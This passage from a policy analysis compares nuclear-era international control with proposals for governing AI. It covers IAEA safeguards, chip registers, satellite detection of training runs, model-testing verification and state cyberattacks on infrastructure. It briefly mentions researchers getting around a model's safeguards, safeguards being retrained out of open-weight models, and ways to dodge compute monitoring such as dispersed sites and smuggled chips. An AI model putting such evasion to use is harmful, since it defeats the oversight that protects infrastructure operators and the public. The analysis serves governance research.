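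This is only one case, and historians know much less about decisions in Moscow than in Washington, so it does not show that international ownership can never work. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the two countries might have reached a bargain more easily if their military strength had been equal, because each could then have given up something similar at each stage.

The talks did not slow the weapons programmes either. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later. Domestic politics also got in the way. Truman had picked Baruch mainly because Congress would accept him, and soon regretted it. American scientists were the plan's best advocates, but during 1946 they put more effort into a law on whether soldiers or civilians should run the country's own atomic programme than into examining the international plan. Supporters of an international AI body could easily make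 the same mistake by giving too much of their time to domestic debates about chatbots.

### What people mean by a Manhattan Project for AI

People have compared very different AI programmes to the Manhattan Project. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on it to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. This proposal is the closest to the original because it involves a country trying to develop a technology before a rival does.

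Chessen and Martell argue that a secret military programme would concentrate power and damage public trust. It could also provoke a race that the United States might lose, since China builds power stations and other large projects much faster. They reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" and expect the country that applies AI most widely to benefit most. They prefer the Apollo programme as a model, which was also expensive and run by the state, but public and civilian. An AI programme on that model would pay for education, energy, safety research and cyber defence, among other things.

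Chessen and Martell are probably right about the economy as a whole, where companies and schools need years to learn to use a new technology. But a state that can find flaws a few months before anyone else might use that time to get into a rival's power grid, and it could stay there after losing its lead. The temptation to work in secret is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than their general argument suggests.

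The US Department of Energy's programme, the Genesis Mission, has a different purpose. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. His order compared the effort's urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's main aim is scientific discovery, and private companies take part.

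The Foundation for American Innovation had proposed a third kind of programme in 2023, in which the government would make the leading AI companies disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. Low-risk work would carry on as before. Companies that built somewhat stronger models would have to accept outside audits and keep the models' parameters secret. The riskiest training would happen only in government data centres disconnected from outside networks. Researchers there would deliberately build dangerous models to learn how they fail, years before companies could afford to build them.

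The Hugging Face break-in strengthens the case for such isolated centres but also shows their risk. A government that trains unusually dangerous models to study them needs better isolation than OpenAI had, and nobody could be sure it had that isolation before the first test.

A programme to repair infrastructure software would be a fourth kind, and it could share the Manhattan Project's clear goal and public money without its secrecy. The figures on Anthropic's dashboard allow a rough estimate of the cost. In November 2026 maintainers had about 4,500 reported flaws that were not known to be patched. Suppose each takes one engineer two weeks to fix and test, and an engineer costs $300,000 a year:

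- 4,500 flaws × 2 weeks = 9,000 weeks, or about 200 years of work
- 200 years × $300,000 = $60 million

If all 28,000 candidate flaws still waiting for review were real, the total cost would rise to a little over $400 million, less than 2 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money. This estimate covers only open-source flaws found by one company, but a group of governments could still afford the work if the true cost were several times higher.

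Old equipment is much more expensive to deal with. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If replacing outdated controllers cost an average of $200,000 per system, the total would be $10 billion for water alone in one country. A government could therefore spend Manhattan Project money on defence without training any new models. The work would require plumbers and electricians as much as AI researchers, which may be why it attracts less attention than a race to AGI.

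### What a joint laboratory could do

Bohr, who had failed to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt, was also among the scientists who lobbied for CERN. European governments wanted to rebuild their science after the war, and particle accelerators were too expensive for most of them to build alone. According to Chatham House, each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council, one for the government and one for science, but has only one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so no large country can veto them.

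Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want to use the same arrangement for research on safer AI. They include the American scientist Gary Marcus and Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI institute. Such a laboratory could produce tests, auditing tools and data that companies have little reason to pay for, and give researchers from poorer countries access to computers they cannot afford. It might also attract scientists who want to work on AI but not for a large technology company.

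Chatham House sees several difficulties with an AI laboratory modelled on CERN. CERN owns the machines its physicists need, whereas an AI laboratory would probably depend on companies for the most capable models and for information about how they were trained. Its staff would learn of new dangers later than the companies' safety teams, which might deter some of the best researchers. Companies might also gain too much influence over the laboratory. If it kept copies of their models, thieves would have another place to steal them from.

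It could also be slow. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest machine, took about a decade to build and involved more than 10,000 scientists and engineers. A data centre is quicker to build because it consists of many similar computers and can start work before all of them arrive. Political agreement may take longer, because CERN's founders were mostly friendly European countries, while the leading AI companies are in the United States and China.

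A joint high-containment laboratory would be a narrower project. It would test dangerous AI models on computers with no link to the outside world, much as biologists keep the most dangerous germs in sealed laboratories. It would need less computing power than a research centre that trained its own models. Its members would have to agree on who may bring in a model, who may see the results and what happens to the laboratory's copy of it after the test. A company would be more willing to take part if it could bring its model on its own machines and remove them afterwards.

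For infrastructure, ordinary equipment is the most useful thing such a laboratory could own. Few countries could afford to build even a simulated network like Britain's Zero Energy. A joint laboratory could buy old pump controllers, hospital devices and electrical switches and connect them as a real operator would, without endangering anyone. It could begin by testing open-weight models, which it could use without any company's consent. Countries that distrust one another could inspect the equipment beforehand and observe the test together.

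The laboratory would also answer one of the objections to inspection in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that a body which only policed others would soon fall behind them. People who attack and repair real equipment every week are more likely to recognise a new method of attack than people who read companies' safety reports. The laboratory's staff would still not see everything that happens inside the companies.

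### Who could own or license the dangerous steps

The nuclear plans assumed that governments controlled the technology. The United States could offer the Authority its factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford because it owned them. Private companies lead in AI, and their costs are already on the scale of a national programme. Chessen and Martell write that training a single model could cost $100 billion by 2027, which is as much as they estimate a year of a Manhattan-sized programme would cost today. An international authority could hardly buy the leading companies, and their governments would not want to give them away.

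AI is also widely used, unlike atomic energy in 1946. Closing Hanford would not have disrupted hospitals, but when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, defenders lost access to them too. The consultants could separate dangerous activities from safe ones fairly well because few people needed enriched uranium. That separation is much harder for frontier models because the same capabilities have both harmful and legitimate uses.

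A public model with safeguards, like Fable 5, is the closest equivalent to denatured fuel, and Amazon researchers got around some of its safeguards within days. In his speech *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch warned that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. An authority that allowed everyone to use restricted models and licensed only the unrestricted ones would similarly depend on the restrictions holding. This would be riskier with open-weight models, because users can retrain them to remove the restrictions.

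Copying is the hardest problem for an authority that owns AI models. An accountant may notice that uranium is missing, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. The consultants wanted to spread nuclear plants among several countries for the sake of balance, but storing copies of a dangerous model in several countries would mainly give thieves more chances to steal it.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is still useful despite such differences, because learning that a policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. Some of the works she reviews identify a part of AI that is more like uranium, usually the advanced chips used to train and run models. Chips are physical objects, a few companies make the best ones, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. An authority could therefore license very large training runs without owning the companies that carry them out. The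 Foundation for American Innovation cautions that any limit based on computing power would have to fall as training became more efficient, and that such a limit could not control models that already exist.

A licence would be easier to accept than ownership, but rivals would still ask who benefits. Hatz cites a study led by Benjamin Boudreaux, which concludes that a country will not see rules as fair if they lock in another country's lead. A limit on new models alone would lock in the current leaders' advantage, because they would keep the models they already have. Fairer rules would also cover the leaders' strongest existing models and take effect for everyone on the same day. They might also give other countries an immediate benefit, such as scans of their hospital and water software. Under Baruch's plan, by contrast, the Soviet Union would have had to wait until the last stage for its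 share of the bargain.

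## Checking that members keep the rules

A limit on large training runs is of little use if nobody can tell when a government ignores it. The American consultants of 1946 thought that inspection alone could not control nuclear plants, but states later chose it anyway. The IAEA uses accounting, inspection and monitoring, together called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

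The International Atomic Energy Agency has usually been good at monitoring the nuclear plants it knows about and much worse at finding secret ones. Inspectors of AI would probably have the same trouble, and some of the rules they checked would cover activities that leave hardly any physical trace.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards begin with a declaration, in which a government lists its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant, if possible before any material arrives. Inspectors use the description to work out how someone could remove material unnoticed and to choose where to measure it.

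The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. About once a year it measures everything in the plant, and the inspectors check this sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The result is seldom exactly zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors can count the rods in a store of sealed fuel rods, but their job is much harder at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. If such a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms could disappear without inspectors being able to prove from the accounts that anything was wrong.

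Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor a plant between visits. A seal lets them tell whether someone has opened a container, though it does not prevent it. During a visit they compare the operator's records with what is in the plant, count items and measure a sample of them. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a government might try to deceive them, such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have left. Inspectors can counter borrowing by arriving at several plants on the same day.

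Inspectors also wipe surfaces with small cloths. A laboratory can detect uranium particles on the cloths, even ones too small to see, and measure how enriched they are. A government that has declared only low enrichment then has to explain any highly enriched particles.

If it cannot, the agency's Board of Governors takes up the matter. The Board has 35 member countries, 13 of which hold their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). It can report a country to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the agency, can impose sanctions or authorise force.

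### How much material matters, and how soon

Inspectors need to know how much missing nuclear material should worry them. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235).

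Inspectors also need to know how quickly they must notice a loss. The agency estimates how long a government would need to turn each material into metal bomb components if everything else was ready. Its traditional goals for detection time roughly match these estimates.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from most other forms | One month |
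| The same materials inside used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Both kinds of number are compromises. A government that took plutonium metal just after a monthly visit could finish its components about three weeks before the next one. The quantities are also disputed. Moore (2025) reports in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium for its own purposes. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier argument that the agency's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large.

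Moore explains that the agency is unlikely to change its thresholds because it is already short of money. If it halved the threshold for plutonium, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. A similar threshold for AI would also determine how many inspectors the new body needs.

### What the accounts missed in Iraq

During the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the fuel of its research reactors and correctly reported that none was missing. But Iraq was also developing uranium enrichment in undeclared buildings, some on the same site. One of its methods used large magnets, as the Manhattan Project had at Oak Ridge, and most foreign experts thought nobody would use that method again.

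The full programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June they photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Without the war, inspectors might have kept reporting for years that nothing was missing from the declared stock.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel for a bomb. Wartime bombing stopped the work, but inspectors came only every six months and might otherwise have noticed too late.

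In 1993 the IAEA started a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. A state that signs it has to report on its nuclear research, uranium mines and production of certain equipment, and inspectors can visit many more places at short notice and take swipe samples. By about 2021 additional protocols were in force in 136 states, according to the IAEA. A government with something to hide can decline to sign, though refusing may attract attention.

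Even this system depends partly on informers. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the agency's inspections followed. An AI agreement should therefore protect employees who report a secret data centre and give them somewhere outside their own country to report it.

### What inspectors caught in North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let safeguards inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and laboratories found from the plutonium's radioactive decay that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times. The declaration was therefore false, but inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium North Korea was hiding. American satellite photographs pointed to two waste sites that might have settled the question.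 When the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

The agency had detected the deception within a year, but the response was weak. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993. In May the Council asked the country to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty one day before the notice period ended. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA seals and cameras.

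That agreement collapsed in 2002. In December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, so other governments knew at once that the freeze was over. In January 2003 it said that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day. The Board reported the country to the Council again in February, but the Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

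*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) identifies two reasons for such failures. The NPT lets any member leave with 90 days' notice, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against a friendly country. An AI treaty could require a longer notice period and oblige a departing member to leave monitoring equipment in place until that period ends. Nothing would force the member to comply, but disconnecting the equipment early would be a clear warning, as the broken seals were.

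Nuclear safeguards are limited by design in the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the NPT. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies them there only at selected facilities under voluntary offers, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. An AI treaty that exempted the leading powers in the same way would miss most of the world's AI computing power. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent, according to figures cited by Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. An AI inspectorate therefore has to begin with the leading powers.

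### Counting chips in declared data centres

The easiest AI rule to check would be a requirement to declare every large data centre and the AI chips in it. An inspector could see the building, its power supply and its cooling equipment, and compare the chips' serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a register that would track each advanced chip from factory to destruction. He thinks it could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, which designs most of the chips; TSMC, which makes them; and the large buyers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be held responsible.

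Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre are missing, checking 300 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, whether the centre should hold 30,000 chips or 145,000. If only one chip in a thousand is missing, the same chance of detection takes about 3,000 checks.

An honest company could undergo these checks without revealing much. An inspector can count chips without learning what calculations the chips perform. Belfield suggests that inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, mainly for signs of tampering.

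Some checks don't require a visit. To check where a chip is, an inspector could send it a coded question and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so moving a chip 8,000 kilometres further away adds at least 80 milliseconds to the round trip. A quick reply proves the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean the network is busy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also considers remote video inspections and random return requests, in which the owner must send back a particular chip at short notice.

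All these methods work best for new chips. Epoch AI has done the most thorough public count of existing ones. It estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). But the large facilities it located contained only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI used public sources and did not look for small sites, so governments could do better, especially if they compared their records.

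### Finding a large training run

A rule against unlicensed training runs is harder to check, because inspectors also have to find the sites that nobody declared. How hard this is depends on the size of the run. Compute, the processing power used to train a model, is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations. Take a run of 5×10^26 FLOP that a developer wants to finish in 100 days. Suppose each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, and uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment:

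- 100 days = 8.64×10^6 seconds
- Work per chip = 4×10^14 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 3.46×10^21 FLOP
- Chips needed = 5×10^26 / 3.46×10^21 ≈ 145,000
- Power = 145,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 200 megawatts

That much power is about the output of a small gas-fired power station. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, so a data centre this large would be hard to miss. A developer could spread the training run over many small sites, but slow connections between them would make it less efficient.

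Many proposed limits are much lower. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found treaty proposals with limits from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The same assumptions give the following sizes:

| Training compute | Where the number comes from | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | The lowest treaty proposal | One chip, for only 29 days | 1.4 kilowatts |
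| 10^24 FLOP | Another treaty proposal | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | The EU's AI Act | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | A US reporting rule of 2023, since revoked | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | The example above | 145,000 | 200 megawatts |

Satellites might miss a training run at the EU's threshold, and enforcing a limit of 10^21 FLOP would require inspectors to look for single chips. Smugglers already move more than enough chips for a run at the EU's threshold. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors dismantled it. At around $30,000 each, that is over 5,000 chips.

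### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared data centre can see that the chips are busy, but not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The operators in these tests were not trying to deceive anyone, and nobody has systematically measured how well the software works against operators who are.

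Software that is 95 per cent accurate would still raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs are undeclared training runs, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind of job correctly. It would catch 95 of the undeclared runs but also flag 495 legitimate jobs. A flag should therefore lead to questions before any accusation, much as a 1 per cent chance of an asteroid impact leads to more observations.

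Repeating part of a declared run would give better evidence. The developer would save the model at intervals and give the inspectors a hash of each version, as Anthropic does for undisclosed flaws. Later the inspectors would choose a short stretch of training, and a computer that both sides trust would repeat it. If the result matched the next saved version, the developer's account of that stretch would probably be true. The inspectors would learn whether the versions matched without seeing the training data or the model's design.

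Hardware attestation could make such checks more routine. A chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement of which software it is running, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Some AI chips already offer attestation to customers who want to protect their data. Its weakness between rival states is that China would have to trust keys installed by an American company, and the United States would have to trust those installed by a Chinese one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors monitor the link between a data centre's chips and the outside world, so that they would not need to trust the chips.

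The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it could show | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Established for export controls, but intrusive |
| Remote video | The same, without a visit after installation | Relatively established |
| Chip register | Who last held each chip | Proposed; companies already hold many of the records |
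| Random return requests | Whether the owner still has a chip | New, but possible with existing technology |
| Attestation by hardware | Which software a chip is running | Available commercially in some chips; unproven between rival states |
| Counters built into chips | How much calculation a chip has done | Needs research; no working prototype suitable for inspection |
| Proof of training | Whether a developer described a run truthfully | Needs research |

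Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and another four years to spread them widely enough. If they began at the end of 2026, they would finish between 2032 and 2034. A treaty drafted in 2027 should therefore rely on visits and records. Ansari also argues that inspectors only need tampering with a chip to leave visible evidence, as it does with nuclear seals, so the chips do not have to be tamper-proof.

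### Confirming that a developer tested its model

A rule that developers must test models before releasing them is easy to check from written records. An inspector can confirm who carried out a test, when, and on which version. To check that the company released the tested version, the inspector can compute a hash of the model's parameters at the time of the test and again after the release. The inspector can do this on the company's own computers, so the parameters never leave the building. Outside testers could also work there, so that the company does not have to send its model abroad.

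When a test finds no dangerous ability in a model, the result is hard to interpret. Rost points out that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium without being able to build a reactor, but AI testers must be skilled enough to draw out whatever the model can do. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

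A model can also become more dangerous after it has passed testing. Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the British testers' spending limit. A customer who spends more, or gives the model better tools, may get results that no tester saw. Checking the hash would not detect this, because the parameters would be the same.

An agreement should commit members to a testing procedure rather than a promise that their models are harmless. It could require an outside test before release, another after six months, and a report to the other members if the second result is much worse. Inspectors could verify each step. They would also have to watch for developers that choose lenient testers, which they could do by sending a few randomly chosen models to a second institute.

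### Why limits on attacks are the hardest to check

If members promised not to use AI against one another's hospitals, power stations and waterworks, an inspector could observe almost nothing that would show whether a government was keeping this promise. Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one. If a copied model runs on 16 chips, they use about 22 kilowatts, as much as one public charging point for electric cars.

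An attack also takes far less computation than training a model. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so one that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs about 2×10^19 FLOP to process 100 million tokens, the limit for one attempt in the British tests. The training run in the example took 25 million times as much. Stealing the model is also quick. A gigabit internet connection can carry a terabyte in a little over two hours, while the IAEA allows at least a week for turning plutonium metal into bomb components. Inspectors can therefore find large training runs much more easily than they can find attacks.

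Inspectors could not establish whether a government was keeping the rules by visiting its cyber agency, even if it let them in. The agency's staff search for flaws in pump controllers both to protect their own country and to attack others, and the work looks the same until someone uses a flaw. Few agencies could prove that they were following the rules without revealing what they know about their rivals.

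Companies that sell access to AI models are easier to check. Auditors could open test accounts, behave like attackers and see how long the company takes to notice. They could also confirm that it keeps records of suspicious use and answers urgent requests from foreign cyber agencies. After an attack, the company could show a small technical team only the records related to the attack, with other customers' names removed. These checks would not cover a government that runs its own copy of a model, and proving which government was behind an attack is a separate problem.

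The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban can fail without inspections. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the convention, and that defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposal for verifying the convention, partly to protect companies' secrets. A similar ban on AI attacks could still be worth having because it would give victims an agreed rule to cite. But waterworks should still fix their security flaws even if their governments have signed such a ban.

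### Few suppliers, but nothing to weigh

A good argument for an "IAEA for AI" is that few companies make advanced chips. Belfield reports that each type of equipment on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory that the chips need. Inspectors could watch these few factories, and a secret factory able to make frontier chips is not feasible today.

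Belfield would also use this concentration for enforcement. Under his proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that accepted inspection could buy large quantities of advanced chips. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost its supply would fall behind without a vote in the Security Council. The threat would be strong against a country that imports its chips, but less so against the United States, where it would be weak. It would also give China another reason to build its own supply chain, although Belfield notes that American export controls already do that.

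Rost objects that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but an AI model's capability cannot be measured in the same way. He and Belfield are both right, because Rost is writing about models and Belfield about the chips that train them. An international body could count chips reliably and still not know how dangerous the models trained on them are.

The same amount of training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP, produces a more capable model every year, so a limit on compute would have to keep falling. By contrast, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is as dangerous now as it was in 1980, when the IAEA published its first safeguards glossary.

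*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting the compute limit with a set of broad tests. The limit would fall when a new model matched earlier models' results with less compute. Some proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would reconsider the limit once a year, and others every couple of months. Parliaments could not ratify a new treaty that often, so the members would have to let a technical panel change the number. They might agree more readily if the panel had to publish how many additional data centres each change would bring under inspection.

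### Cheaper training and open-weight models

More efficient training will eventually weaken even a well-run inspectorate. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 200 megawatts to train would take less than 10 after about four and a half years, and satellites could no longer reliably find the site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before other parts of an agreement do. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would remain possible for longer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that small secret data centres may stay outside any monitoring system.

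A chip register is worth starting early, even before governments agree on what it will enforce, because every year without one adds to the stock of unregistered chips that inspectors would later have to find. Once a register covered all new chips, that stock would stop growing and slowly become obsolete, though even old chips can run a stolen model.

Open-weight models limit control more immediately, because an attacker who uses one does not need a training run that an inspector could find. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and people can run reduced versions of some on home computers. Most are harmless, but removing the safeguards from a capable one is cheap and takes far too little compute to reach any threshold.

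Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering an alternative would push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers. Poorer countries would suffer most, since many cannot train their own models. He would keep the models available and build controls into the chips that run them. His argument about poorer countries is persuasive, but his remedy is less convincing for the next decade because it depends on chips that companies have not built and would leave millions of older ones uncontrolled.

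Control is most practical before a developer publishes a model. Inspectors could easily detect a breach, because anyone can see that a model is online, but they could not undo it. An agreement could require developers to give defenders a capable open-weight model perhaps 90 days before they publish it, which is the usual deadline for fixing a privately reported flaw. Makers of pump controllers and hospital equipment could use that time to find and patch the flaws that the model can detect. Operators of machines that manufacturers no longer support would at least have time to disconnect them from the internet.

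## Bringing in rival states

A government can let inspectors count its chips while its own hackers are inside a neighbour's power grid. If it reports a flaw in a pump controller to an AI warning body, it may be closing a way into a rival's waterworks that its own intelligence service was saving for a war. Asteroid monitoring does not create this conflict of interest. Governments might quarrel over where a badly deflected asteroid would land, but no state wants it to hit Earth, and none loses a weapon when astronomers publish an orbit.

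### What states already do to each other's infrastructure

The clearest record of damage comes from Ukraine. A year after the power cuts of December 2015, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The attackers used Industroyer, a program that sends commands directly to grid equipment. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, over these and other attacks. Russia denies carrying them out.

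In February 2024 US agencies and their partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain said that a hacking group called Volt Typhoon worked for the Chinese state. They said it had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. The group had taken little of value to a spy, so the agencies concluded that it wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis. It mostly used tools already on the machines, which left little for antivirus software to find.

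China's computer virus centre replied that Volt Typhoon was a criminal gang, and that American agencies had invented the story to win bigger budgets. However, private firms found some of the evidence independently. Microsoft had described the group in 2023, and the security company Dragos found that it had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials at a private meeting in Geneva had taken remarks by Chinese officials as a tacit admission.

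Other states accuse the United States of similar behaviour. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, although neither has admitted doing so. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American forces had placed malicious code in Russia's power grid, a claim President Trump denied. In October 2025 China's security ministry accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time, on which power and payment systems depend.

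Some of these claims may be false, and outsiders can check few of them. But governments clearly believe them, so each will suspect that any rival in a warning body wants to protect its own waterworks and find the weak points in everyone else's.

### What the UN norm of 2015 covers

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour online. Under one norm, states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or stops it from serving the public, where this would breach international law. Under others, they should protect their own critical infrastructure and help a country that requests assistance during an attack. On 23 December 2015, the day intruders switched off the Ukrainian substations, the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the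 experts' report.

The norm is not binding, and it covers only acts that already break international law, though states disagree about which cyber operations do. It does not clearly forbid a state from staying inside a water utility's network for five years without altering anything. In wartime, an army may lawfully attack a power station if the station serves a military purpose.

An AI agreement could go further by forbidding states to enter certain systems at all. A water company that found an intruder would then not need to show what the intruder intended. Intelligence services would resist a long list of such systems, so the list might have to begin with hospitals, drinking water and the safety systems of nuclear plants.

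The UN has had more success setting up contacts between states. In May 2024 it opened a directory in which each state can name a diplomat and a technical expert to call about a serious cyber incident. More than 100 states joined within about a year, and UN staff send test messages to see who replies. In July 2025 all member states agreed to replace a series of temporary working groups with a permanent Global Mechanism, which holds a yearly plenary and decides by consensus. Rivals agreed to take part because of the consensus rule, which also lets any one of them block a decision.

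The directory is the more useful of the two for infrastructure because it includes countries that a group of rich states would not invite. A warning body could use it immediately if the technical contact in each country can reach infrastructure operators.

### Why attribution is slow and disputed

To find out who was behind an attack, investigators compare its code, rented machines, victims and the intruders' working hours with those of earlier attacks. Intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages or information from spies, which they usually cannot publish. An accused government can then complain, sometimes fairly, that nobody has shown it the proof.

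Attackers can also forge the clues. The program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korea, but researchers at the security firm Kaspersky showed that someone had planted them. American prosecutors later charged the GRU with this attack too.

Even honest experts can disagree about who carried out an attack. In December 2025 intruders damaged control equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and attacked a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The security firm ESET linked the attack to a GRU group. Poland's national response team linked it to a different group, which Western governments associate with Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. Both findings pointed to Russia, but they would not have satisfied a treaty that required proof of which organisation gave the order.

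Governments can act faster when they want to. Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack on the Viasat satellite network during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine within 75 days. The charges over the first Ukrainian power cut took almost five years.

AI could make attribution harder, because a model can write new code for every attack and so remove the habits that investigators look for. Groups that use the same model may also look alike. But if attackers use a model on the developer's computers, the developer may have a record of every request. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Outside researchers complained that the company had published too little for anyone to check its claim.

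All this makes punishment late and rare. The European Union first imposed cyber sanctions in July 2020, three years after WannaCry, one of the attacks they punished. The countries most often accused of such attacks have vetoes in the UN Security Council.

Warnings, repairs and a technical account of the attack can all come before anyone identifies the attacker. A new body's technicians could publish which flaw the intruders used, how they reached the pumps and whether an AI model helped them, and let each government decide who was responsible. The members of the chemical weapons treaty went further in 2018, voting 82 to 24, against Russian opposition, to let the treaty's staff name those responsible for attacks in Syria. That treaty already had its members when the vote divided them. A new body that demanded the same power at its founding might never persuade the states it most needs to join.

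### From Geneva to the incident channel

The United States and China have been talking about AI on and off since 2023. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised the talks at a meeting near San Francisco. At a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

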